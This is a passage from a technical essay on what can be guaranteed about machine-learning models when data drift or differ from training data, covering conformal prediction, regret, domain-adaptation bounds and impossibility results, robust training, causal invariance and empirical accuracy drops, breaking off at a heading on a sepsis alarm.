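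Suppose that cases are independent and that the distribution moves by at most 0.001 in total variation with each new case. With 1,000 equally weighted calibration cases, the guarantee allows a coverage loss of up to 100 percentage points, which makes it vacuous. If the weight instead shrinks by 5% with each step back in time, the possible loss is only 3.8 points, so a 90% interval still has at least 86.2% coverage. However, the interval is then based on the equivalent of about 20 cases, which makes it less precise and often wider. If the weight shrinks by more than 10% per step, the old scores have too little weight to support a 90% interval, so the method returns every possible value.

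Barber and colleagues also prove a sharper version that compares only the prediction errors before and after the swap. This helps when the drift affects inputs the model doesn't use. On records of electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below 90% over a long period, while the coverage of the weighted version stayed close to 90%.

The bound needs no assumption about the data, but calculating it requires knowing how fast the distribution changes. A rough idea of the drift is enough to choose sensible weights, as Barber and colleagues point out, but not to calculate the coverage. A developer also can't use the theorem to predict whether coverage will be too low or too high. The intervals will miss too often if stays become more variable, and will be wider than necessary if stays become more regular. An older method, from *Conformal Prediction Under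 Covariate Shift* (2019), uses the data to choose weights that correct for a known change in the inputs.

### A guarantee without a distribution

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped all conditions on the distribution. Their method makes predictions one after another and learns the true value after each one. It replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working level α_t, and adjusts it by the rule

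α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 if it did not. The step size γ is a small positive number. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working level by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.001. The level therefore stays balanced when one interval in ten misses.

The proof needs two steps. First, the working level cannot go far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the method returns all possible values, which cannot miss, so the level rises again. If it exceeds 1, the method returns an empty set, which always misses, so the level falls. Second, the final level equals the starting level plus γ times the sum of all the differences α − err_t. Since the final level stays within a narrow range, so does the sum. After T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

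(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ).

For a starting level of 0.1, a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 predictions, this is 0.91 / 10 = 0.091. The guarantee is then only that the share of misses lies between 0.9% and 19.1%. The table shows the effect of other step sizes.

| Step size γ | Fall in level after a miss | Guaranteed margin after 1,000 predictions | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0045 | 18.1 points | 1.8 points |
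| 0.01 | 0.009 | 9.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 1.9 points | 0.2 points |

Larger steps give a tighter guarantee but make the intervals jump between too wide and too narrow. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 because it kept the level fairly stable. They predicted the daily volatility of share prices with a target coverage of 90%, and measured coverage over periods of 500 trading days. With a fixed level, coverage moved far from the target, for instance for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. Gibbs and Candès chose the four stocks in the main comparison from 12 because the fixed method clearly failed on them, so the comparison overstates how badly the fixed method does. They report that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

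The theorem assumes nothing about the data, but it does require the true value to become known before the next prediction, or at least soon after. A hospital that predicts five-year survival, for example, cannot adjust its intervals daily. The user must also accept that some intervals may cover all possible values, which makes them count as hits but leaves them uninformative. If the level starts at 0.1 and the step size is 0.01, twelve misses in a row push the level below zero, and at least the next eight intervals are then of this kind.

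The guarantee depends only on the record of hits and misses, which makes it easy to extend but also weak. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the intervals are built and keeps the long-run guarantee because the update rule stays the same. An appendix to *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a method that doesn't use the data at all. It returns the widest possible interval for 90% of the predictions and an interval of width zero for the remaining 10%, so its intervals are useless even though its long-run coverage is right. Adaptive conformal inference is better than this because of the quality of the model and the scores, which are not part of the theorem.

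Recent work has tried to add guarantees about individual predictions. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the error over short periods without requiring the developer to know the size of the shift, but turning this bound into a statement about coverage requires a smoothness assumption. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, assume that the data are independent, though their distribution may jump or drift. When their algorithm detects signs of a change, it rebuilds its calibration set from newer data. They add up the gaps between the target coverage and the coverage at each step, given the past, and prove that no method can improve on their algorithm's total by more than a logarithmic factor. By this measure, the useless method above would miss the target at every step. The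 independence assumption excludes many time series.

Gui and colleagues studied the opposite problem of how much protection against arbitrary data worsens the intervals when the data are in fact i.i.d. Even a forecaster who knows the distribution and issues perfect 90% intervals will not miss exactly 10% of the time. Over a million predictions, the number of misses has a standard deviation of 300. Adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.01 keeps the number of misses within 91 of its target, however long it runs. It can do this only by making some intervals too wide or too narrow to offset earlier chance deviations. Gui and colleagues prove that if the permitted deviation in the share of misses over T predictions shrinks no faster than 1/√T, an algorithm can stay within it on every data sequence and still learn as quickly as split conformal prediction on i.i.d. data, up to a constant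 factor, but that if it must shrink faster, the intervals on i.i.d. data necessarily get worse. Their own algorithm uses split conformal prediction and departs from it only when the share of misses is about to leave the permitted range.

### Regret

Online learning is the study of algorithms that predict, see the result and adjust, and it has another guarantee that needs no distribution. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best single rule in a fixed set, chosen with hindsight:

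Regret_T = Σ ℓ_t(θ_t) − min over θ of Σ ℓ_t(θ),

where θ_t is the rule that the algorithm used in round t and ℓ_t is the loss in that round. A standard algorithm for N rules gives each a weight, reduces the weight exponentially with the rule's losses, and picks a rule at random in proportion to the weights. If losses lie between 0 and 1, its expected regret after T rounds is at most √(T ln N / 2), for a suitable choice of the rate at which weights fall. With 10 rules and 10,000 rounds, this is 107, or about 0.011 per round.

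Dividing the regret bound by T gives √(ln N / (2T)), the same expression as in the margin for a finite class of models, without the δ term. The finite-class bound limits the loss on future examples, but requires i.i.d. data. The regret bound holds for any sequence of losses, because the only probability in it comes from the algorithm's own random choices. However, it only compares past losses with each other, so the algorithm can have low regret and a high loss if all ten rules are bad. Low regret up to today also gives no information about tomorrow's loss.

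Low regret does not imply the right coverage either. The usual loss for choosing the cut-off q is the pinball loss, which is proportional to the distance between q and the actual score, with a heavier penalty when q is too low. If an opponent always places the score just above the cut-off, every interval misses, but the loss is almost zero and so regret is low. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, show that low regret gives the right coverage for i.i.d. outcomes if the algorithm ignores the inputs, but not for arbitrary data. Low swap regret is a stricter condition, which requires low regret on every group of rounds in which the algorithm used the same cut-off. With mildly smooth data, it is equivalent to the right coverage for each cut-off separately. The method that alternates between the widest interval and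 an empty one does not meet this condition, because its coverage is 100% for one cut-off and zero for the other.

Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, explain why adaptive conformal inference still achieves its coverage. The gradient of a loss is its slope, which shows which way to adjust the prediction. For the pinball loss, the slope depends only on whether the interval missed, not by how much. If the slopes average to zero, the share of misses equals α. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this condition neither implies low regret nor follows from it. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) connects the two ideas by computing regret from the slopes instead of the losses. If this version of regret grows slowly enough and the scores do not grow too fast, long-run coverage follows.

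### Predictions that change the outcome

Sometimes the distribution changes because of the model. If a navigation service forecasts a long delay on a bridge, drivers take other routes and the delay shrinks. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) calls such predictions performative. It replaces the single data distribution with a function that assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) that arises when people use θ. It then evaluates θ by its performative risk, the expected loss of θ on data from D(θ).

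Suppose the average delay on the bridge is 30 minutes when nobody sees a forecast, and each minute of forecast delay reduces the actual delay by half a minute. The service starts with a forecast of 30 minutes, and the average delay falls to 15. It retrains on the new data and forecasts 15, so drivers return and the delay rises to 22.5. The next forecasts are 22.5, 18.75 and about 20.6, approaching 20, the only forecast that comes true once people have seen it. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces.

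Repeated retraining does not always converge. If each forecast minute removed a full minute of delay, the forecast would alternate between 30 and 0 for ever. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining converges to a unique stable model if the sensitivity s is smaller than c/b. When the model's parameters move by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most s times that distance. They measure the distribution's movement by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The constant c is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters change, and b is the largest rate at which its slope changes with the parameters or the data. For a squared error in the bridge example, c and b are equal, so the condition is that s is below 1. In the convergent case s is 0.5, and each retraining halves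 the gap to the stable forecast.

A generalisation bound may not hold once a new model is in use, because the test data were collected under the previous one. The forecast of 15 minutes fits the data collected under the forecast of 30, and a test set of any size from that period would confirm the fit. Once drivers see the new forecast, it is wrong by 7.5 minutes on average. Under the sensitivity condition, if the loss is the absolute error, the risk can rise by at most s times the change in the forecast, which is 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 minutes here. At the stable forecast, the training data and the data in use have the same distribution, so ordinary bounds apply again. But the sensitivity condition must hold for every pair of models, and the service has seen how drivers react to only a few.

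A stable model may not be the one with the lowest performative risk. If delays vary less when the bridge is emptier, a forecast slightly above 20 minutes has a lower expected squared error, because it makes delays easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two models are close when the sensitivity is low. A low performative risk may also not be what drivers want, since the service could reduce its error by steering them.

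The guarantee of adaptive conformal inference still holds under this kind of feedback, because it covers every sequence of outcomes, including one that reacts to the intervals. A regret bound also still holds, but it only compares the published forecasts with other forecasts on the delays that actually occurred. If the service had published another forecast, the delays would have been different, and regret doesn't measure how that forecast would have done.

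## What can be promised when the data in use differ from the training data?

Adaptive conformal inference can adjust to any change in the data because it receives the true value after each prediction. A hospital that installs a diagnostic model from elsewhere has to decide whether to trust it before any such feedback arrives. Without that feedback, any bound on the model's risk at the hospital needs a condition that links the distribution behind the training and test data, P, to the distribution in use, P′. The model's risks under P and P′ are written R and R′.

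### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* describes models that predict from a mammogram whether a mass is malignant. Their performance dropped when researchers moved them from Duke University data to Emory University data and to the iCAD dataset. Let the input X be the mammogram and the patient's age, and let the label Y be "malignant" or "benign".

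Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the probability of each label given the input unchanged. Emory's patients were younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older. If a mass of a given appearance in a woman of a given age is equally likely to be malignant at all three sites, the difference in age is a covariate shift.

Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. Of the 78 test masses from Duke, 36 were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in iCAD. If malignant masses have the same distribution of appearances in all three sources, and benign masses do too, this is a label shift. Suppose an irregular outline is four times as common among malignant masses as among benign ones. By Bayes' rule, a mass with an irregular outline then has a 77% chance of being malignant at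 Duke but 59% at Emory. Covariate shift requires the probability of each label given the input to stay the same, so the two kinds of shift usually exclude each other. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that both can hold if the input determines the label with certainty.

Concept shift is a change in the probability of the labels given the input, while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Two hospitals could see identical mammograms and still find different rates of cancer if their patients differ in a genetic risk that the model has no data on. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists both unobserved factors like this and different standards of care among the causes of concept shift between groups of cancer patients.

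In practice, different kinds of shift often occur together. Age and prevalence both differ across the Duke, Emory and iCAD data, for example, and *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a method designed for one kind of shift cannot handle a mixture.

If nothing links the two distributions, no promise is possible. If a model is wrong on 2% of the old hospital's cases, its error rate will be 100% at a clinic that sees only cases like those 2%, and 98% at a clinic that sees the same cases as the old hospital but with every label reversed. *Causality matters in medical imaging* concludes that without any assumption about the difference, learning from the training set is "arguably pointless".

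### Limits on how far the distribution moves

One possible link limits how much more common any kind of case can become. Suppose that P′(A) ≤ B · P(A) for every event A, so that no group of cases is more than B times as likely in use as it was before. "The model is wrong" is one such event, so

R′ ≤ B · R.

With a risk R of 2% and B = 10, the risk in use, R′, is at most 20%. The factor B also multiplies the sampling error. If the 2% is a measured error on 10,000 test examples, then with 95% confidence R is at most 3.2%, by Hoeffding's inequality, and R′ is at most 32%.

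A developer can put an upper limit on B if the only change is in the mix of known sources. Suppose several hospitals supplied the training data. If each hospital keeps seeing the same kinds of patients, and no hospital's share of the cases grows more than tenfold, then B is at most 10. The data alone can't establish that B is this small. For example, a disorder that affects one in 100,000 patients in the training population will probably be missing from 10,000 training records, but if it affects 5% of patients at a new hospital, B is at least 5,000.

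Another limit uses d, the total variation distance between P and P′, with which Barber and colleagues measured drift. No event, including a mistake by the model, changes its probability by more than d, so for any loss between 0 and 1

R′ ≤ R + d.

If the risk is 2% and the distance is 0.05, the risk in use is at most 7%. The distance must compare inputs and labels together. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a version that compares only the inputs and adds a separate term for the change in labelling.

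A hospital could guarantee a distance of at most 0.05 if it knew that 95% of its cases would still come from the old source, whatever the other 5% were. But Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that nobody can estimate the distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. The distance is defined over every event, and a finite sample can't determine the probabilities of them all.

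Which of the two limits is more useful depends on the shift. If a new clinic treats only the oldest tenth of the old hospital's patients, B is 10 and d is 0.9, so the limit is 20% using B and 92% using d. If 5% of the cases in use are of a kind that never occurred before, no finite B exists, but the limit from total variation distance is 7%.

### Importance weighting

Both limits allow for the worst case. A developer who knows how the inputs have changed can calculate the new risk exactly, under covariate shift, by counting each old case in proportion to how much more common it has become:

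R′ = average over P of w(X) · loss, where w(x) = p′(x) / p(x).

Here p and p′ are the probabilities (or densities) of the input x. The formula works because multiplying by w replaces p(x) with p′(x) in the average. Suppose 80% of the old patients are over 50, and the model is wrong on 1% of them and on 6% of the younger ones, so its risk is 2%. If only 40% of the new patients are over 50, older patients get a weight of 0.5 and younger ones a weight of 3. The weighted error is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1% + 0.2 × 3 × 6% = 4%. The limit from the density ratio is 6%, and the limit from total variation distance is 42%.

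The formula fails if some inputs that occur in use never occur in the training data. Men occasionally get breast cancer, but if the training data contain no men, p(x) is zero for every male patient. The weighted average then leaves men out, and no weighting of the women's records can show how the model does on them. If men make up 5% of the new patients, the true risk could be up to five percentage points above the weighted figure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, presents this as an impossibility result, noting that making the inputs look similar cannot create labels where the training data have no information.

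Weights can also be finite but too large to be useful. Under label shift, the weight depends only on the label, w(y) = p′(y) / p(y). To predict performance at Emory from the iCAD masses, a developer would have to give each of iCAD's two benign masses a weight of about 166. Those two would then make up 74% of the weighted total.

The developer can often estimate new label proportions without any new labels. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) does this with the predictions of an existing model, which need not be accurate. Suppose a model flags 90% of malignant masses and 10% of benign ones, and at a new hospital it flags 30% of all masses. If s is the share of malignant masses there, then 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.3, so s is 25%. This calculation assumes label shift, which means that the 90% and 10% rates still hold at the new hospital. If a different scanner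 makes the model flag 20% of benign masses, the true share is about 14%, and the developer cannot detect the error from the 30% figure alone.

In most applications the developer has to estimate w, and existing theory only partly covers this case. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the literature assumes the ratio is bounded or known exactly. It estimates an unbounded ratio from unlabelled data, cuts off extreme values and proves how fast the resulting estimate converges. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) studies label shift when the outcome is a continuous number, such as days in hospital, and traces how error in the estimated ratio affects the final predictions. Earlier optimal rates for that problem assumed the true ratio was known.

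Weights are sometimes unnecessary for training, as opposed to evaluation. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) presents a theorem by Ge and colleagues for the case where the chosen family of models contains the true relation between inputs and labels. Ordinary fitting on the old data can then recover this relation, which under covariate shift also holds for the new data. For a real disease, however, nobody knows that the model family contains the exact relation.

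### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

To get a distance that samples can settle, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues counted only the events that matter to a given class H of classifiers. Their bound holds for every model h in H:

R′(h) ≤ R(h) + D + λ.

The divergence term D is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree on old inputs and how often they disagree on new ones. The joint error λ is the lowest value of R(g) + R′(g) that any single model g in H achieves.

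The proof takes three steps. Let g be the model with the lowest joint error.

1. In use, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree. So R′(h) is at most R′(g) plus the rate of disagreement between h and g on new inputs.
2. By the definition of D, that rate is at most D higher than the rate of disagreement on old inputs.
3. On old inputs, h and g can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most R(h) + R(g).

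Adding these up gives R(h) + D + R(g) + R′(g), and the last two terms are λ.

Unlabelled inputs from both hospitals are enough to estimate D, provided H is not too rich. In practice, developers only approximate D, by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and measuring how well it does. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, note that computing such distances takes exponential time even for classifiers with a flat boundary between classes.

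λ is a bigger problem, because R′(g) depends on labels from the new hospital. With R = 2% and D = 3 percentage points, the bound is 5% plus λ, and someone who quotes 5% has dropped a condition. A radiologist who knows both hospitals might have good reason to believe that one rule works well at both, but this is a judgement that no unlabelled data can confirm. And anyone who does have new labels hardly needs the bound. With 1,000 labelled cases from the new hospital, Hoeffding's inequality limits R′ directly, with a margin of 3.9 percentage points and no assumption about the old hospital.

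### Why the unobservable term cannot go away

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can avoid λ by making better use of the unlabelled data. Their construction uses points on a line, which one can picture as laboratory readings between 0 and 1 with six decimal places. The old hospital's analyser produces only readings that end in an odd digit, and the new hospital's analyser only readings that end in an even digit. All the patients at the old hospital are healthy, and all those at the new hospital are ill. The models in H are thresholds, which classify a patient as ill if the reading is below some cut-off and healthy if it is above.

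Covariate shift holds here because no exact reading occurs at both hospitals, so no reading has two different probabilities of illness. D is almost zero because any two thresholds disagree only on an interval of readings, and every interval contains nearly the same share of the odd readings as of the even ones. Each hospital also has a threshold that makes no mistakes there. But the threshold that is perfect at the old hospital classifies everyone as healthy, which is wrong for every patient at the new hospital, and the joint error λ is almost 100%.

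The theorem follows from a comparison with a second possible world, in which the new patients are all healthy. The learner has labelled readings from the old hospital and unlabelled readings from the new one, and these are the same in both worlds. Any model it returns is right about each new patient in one world and wrong in the other, so the model's two error rates add up to 100%. In at least one of the worlds, the learner therefore has an error rate of 50% or more with probability at least one half, however much data of this kind it has.

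Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also prove that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough if the divergence D is large. By the earlier bound, a small D and a small λ together are enough. Covariate shift, the assumption practitioners invoke most, can't replace either condition.

The case of odd and even digits, though it looks contrived, shows that covariate shift is a weak assumption for finely measured inputs. When the range of possible inputs is much larger than the two samples, the same input will hardly ever appear in both, so any labels are consistent with covariate shift. The condition is useful only with a further assumption, such as that similar readings have similar labels or that the density ratio is bounded, and the digits violate both. Even under strong further assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows, as Ben-David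 and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*.

Reweighting can therefore do harm. In another example from the impossibility paper, with numbers added, the old patients' readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Patients are ill below 0.7, healthy between 0.7 and 0.9, and ill again above 0.9. The best threshold is 0.7, which has an error rate of 10% because it classes patients above 0.9 as healthy. All the new patients have readings above 0.9, so ordinary training classes them as healthy. A learner that reweights the old data relies only on the old patients above 0.9, and so classes the new patients as ill. The learner's data are the same whether readings above 0.9 still indicate illness, in which case reweighting is right about every new patient and ordinary training about none, or the new patients are in fact healthy and the results are reversed.

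Domain-adversarial training, a popular family of methods, has a related weakness. It trains a network to turn inputs into internal features from which a second network cannot tell old cases from new ones. This makes D small, and training on the old labels makes R small. But Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019) point out in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* that these are only two of the three terms. The third, λ, can still be large, as the breast masses show. If Duke's and Emory's features have exactly the same distribution, any classifier that uses them flags the same share of masses at both sites. But 46% of Duke's masses are malignant and 26% of Emory's, so the classifier's error rates at the two sites must add up to at least 20%. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a small example in which the training objective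 is at its minimum and the error in use is arbitrarily bad.

Recent theory has improved the other terms. The usual guarantee for a well-trained model is the lowest error in H on the old data, plus λ, plus a divergence. In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos (2026) removes the first term by training the model so that no classifier in H disagrees with it much more often than that classifier disagrees with the true labels. If one classifier is the best at both hospitals, with 10% error at each, λ is 20%, and the guarantee improves from 30% plus the divergence to 20% plus the divergence. λ remains, and Stavropoulos repeats that nobody can generally estimate it without labels from the new distribution. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) criticises the joint-error term as loose, and adds that existing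 bounds which directly measure the change in labelling also use a quantity that cannot be estimated. It proposes an estimable bound, but by the impossibility theorems, estimating a change in labelling requires labels from both distributions or a further assumption. Some newer learners may withhold a prediction when they detect a shift, so the question becomes what one can test instead of what one can promise.

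### Distributionally robust training

A developer who can't predict the new distribution may still want to prepare for every distribution close to the old one. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, measure closeness by a Wasserstein distance, as Perdomo and colleagues did for performative predictions, but they replace the distance each case moves with a more general cost, c. They usually set c to the squared distance between the case's old and new inputs. Unlike a density ratio, the Wasserstein distance can be small even when the new inputs never occurred before.

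Training repeats two steps. For an example z, the program searches for an altered version z′ with a high loss at a low cost, that is, with the largest value of loss(z′) − γ · c(z′, z). The number γ is a price that the developer sets. The program then adjusts the model to reduce its loss on z′. If φ(z) is the largest value for example z, the certificate states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

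R′ ≤ γρ + average of φ over the training set + a sampling margin

for every distribution P′ within distance ρ of P. Most of the proof is one line. By the definition of φ, the loss at z′ is at most φ(z) + γ · c(z′, z) for any pair of cases. Averaging this over the cheapest way of turning P into P′ gives the average of φ plus γρ. The sampling margin covers the step from the training set to P.

The certificate requires i.i.d. training data, a bounded loss and a search for z′ that finds the true maximum. Such a search is feasible when the loss changes smoothly with the input and γ is high enough to keep the alterations small. For networks with ReLUs (a common type of unit with a sharp bend in its response), finding the worst alteration is NP-hard, so Sinha and colleagues used smoother units. They warn that the bounds may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications. In their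 plots, the certificate was close to the worst-case loss on test data, but they left the sampling margin out of the plotted certificate.

The remaining condition is that the distribution in use lies within ρ of the training distribution. Suppose the average of φ is 0.04 and γ is 2. Leaving out the sampling margin, a radius of 0.01 limits the expected loss to 0.06, and a radius of 0.1 limits it to 0.24. The theorem is valid for both radii. Training produces one particular radius, the average size of the alterations it found, and the certificate is tightest there. But this radius depends only on the penalty γ, the model and the old data, so the claim that the new hospital lies within it needs separate justification.

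This is hard even for an expert, because the distance is in units such as squared differences between pixels. A slightly brighter scanner can move every image a long way in these units without changing any diagnosis. In their classification experiments, Sinha and colleagues made the cost of changing a label infinite, since they wanted to defend against altered images. With this cost, the distance between Duke and Emory is infinite, because altering images alone cannot change the share of malignant masses from 46% to 26%. A certificate that uses this cost therefore covers no change in prevalence, however small.

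Newer work on learning from several training sources has the same gap. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) bounds the risk on an unseen distribution. The bound adds terms that a developer can measure on the training sources to a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the unseen distribution and a mixture based on those sources. The developer can't measure that distance before seeing the new data.

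### Causal invariance

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also asked for assumptions that are "user friendly", meaning that an expert in the field could judge whether they hold. Few experts have an opinion about a Wasserstein radius, but many know something about what causes what. Causal invariance builds on that knowledge. A set S of features is invariant if

P′(Y | X_S) = P(Y | X_S)

for every environment in which people might use the model, where X_S is the part of the input that belongs to S. In other words, covariate shift holds for these features, though perhaps not for the rest. A model that uses only S then has the same error rate at every hospital among patients with the same values of those features. Its overall risk can still change with the mix of patients, but it can never exceed the highest error rate for any combination of values.

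The argument for the condition is that mechanisms tend to be more stable than correlations. Suppose the old hospital sends suspicious cases to a particular scanner, which leaves a mark on the image. The mark predicts malignancy there, but not at a hospital that has only one scanner. A developer who knows why the mark appears can remove it, and can justify doing so to a radiologist without any data from the new hospital. *Causality matters in medical imaging* argues that developers can use such reasoning to identify the special situations in which a model can be transferred directly, and to help correct biases in others.

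One objection is that the stable mechanism may run from the label to the input. A tumour causes the irregular outline on a mammogram, so the stable quantity is the probability of the outline given the tumour. In the earlier example, the probability of a tumour given the outline fell from 77% to 59%, although the disease had not changed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* notes that covariate shift is a suitable assumption when a model predicts effects from causes, and label shift when it infers causes from effects. The developer has to know which assumption applies, but *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* shows that several causal structures can produce the same covariate shift.

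Important causes may also be missing from the data. If an unrecorded gene affects the outcome and is more common at the new hospital, P(Y | X_S) can change for any choice of S. Comparing several hospitals can rule out features whose relation to the outcome differs between them, but a relation that is the same at all of them may just reflect a shared practice. If they all send suspicious cases to the marked scanner, for example, the mark will appear invariant.

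Invariance can also reduce accuracy. The scanner mark is real evidence at any hospital that follows the old referral practice, so a model that ignores it is less accurate there. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes a similar point about hiding which source a case came from, since the source may carry information about the label, or two sources may need different decision rules. Evidence from practice is mixed. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites a study of the eICU dataset in which several leading methods failed to improve predictions of in-hospital deaths when researchers moved models between hospitals.

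## How much is lost when the conditions fail in practice?

When a model is used on data that differ from its test data, almost any outcome is possible in theory, so the only way to find out how much accuracy real models lose is to measure it. Researchers have done this for image classifiers, a hospital alarm and language models.

### Rebuilt test sets

Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They tried to keep every condition intact by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. Every published model they tested lost accuracy, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9%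 to 72.2%.

Chance can't explain this, because at 95% confidence Hoeffding's margin is 0.5 points for the 50,000 original ImageNet images and 1.2 points for the 10,000 new ones. Overuse of the original images is also an unlikely cause, because gains on them carried over in full to the new ones. The remaining explanation is that the two sets come from different distributions. To see how sensitive accuracy is to such differences, Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. The sets differed only in selection frequency, the share of workers who had picked an image as an example of its class.

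| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule thus moved accuracy by about 14 points, although all three sets would fit the same short description of ImageNet.

Part of the loss in the first row came from the matching. Only about ten workers judged each image, so the measured frequencies contained chance errors. When a new image had a high measured frequency, this was often partly due to chance, and the image was harder than its score suggested. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias, which left only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point loss unexplained. This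 supports the view that the distribution had changed, since most of the loss came from images that were harder, at least for models. In a small test on CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on the old and new images that were hardest for the models.

These experiments and the networks used in them are now old, but the results still give reason to doubt that two data sets share a distribution just because the same procedure produced them.

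### The line between old and new accuracy

On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model that scored 80% on the old images would be expected to score about 69% on the new ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for similar linear relationships elsewhere. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on old data. They used a scale that stretches the regions near 0% and 100%, and measured the fit by R², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for.

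R² was 0.997 for one rebuilt version of CIFAR-10 and still 0.984 for satellite images, where the training data came from 2002 to 2013 and the new data from 2016 to 2018. The limit R + d from total variation distance does not predict this linear pattern. Satellite images from different years hardly overlap pixel for pixel, so d is probably close to 1 and the limit is vacuous. A developer who has tested several models on both kinds of data can still fit a line to the results and forecast how the next model will do. But the forecast is based on past cases, and no theorem guarantees that the next model will lie on the line.

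Sometimes the line is weak or absent. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, R² was 0.881 for networks pretrained on ImageNet, but only 0.536 for networks that were not. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the relation between two subgroups of the data bends into a crescent when the data contain spurious correlations, such as the scanner mark that went with malignant masses at only one hospital. Spurious correlations also undermine a popular method that forecasts accuracy without new labels, using how often pairs of models agree on the new inputs. Agreement is then higher than accuracy, so the forecast tends to be too high.

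The relation can even reverse, so that the models with the highest accuracy on old data have the lowest on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows this on artificial and real data, and proves conditions under which linear classifiers must have a large error on new data. Wrong labels in the training data, combined with many features unrelated to the true label, are enough to cause the reversal. A model that fits the wrong labels has to rely on those features. This may barely reduce its accuracy on the old data, but the features can take other values in new data.

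### Equal on the test, unequal in use

Miller and colleagues found their most troubling exception in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from breast cancer patients. Models must recognise tumour tissue in images from a hospital that supplied no training data and stains and scans its slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained after averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

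D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

An i.i.d. guarantee can't help a developer choose between models with the same test accuracy, even if some will be accurate at the next hospital and others will do no better than chance. The limit on risk from a held-out test set depends only on the measured error, the number of examples and δ, so all models with 95% accuracy on the same test have the same limit. A description-length bound would give some of them lower limits than others, but these limits also apply only to risk at the old hospitals.

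A few labels from the new hospital are much more useful. Suppose the developer tests 20 candidates on 100 new images, each from a different patient. The finite-class bound then has a margin of 17 points, so a candidate that misclassifies 5% of those images has a risk of at most 22% at that hospital. The limit is loose, but it shows that the candidate does better than guessing.

### A sepsis alarm in four health systems

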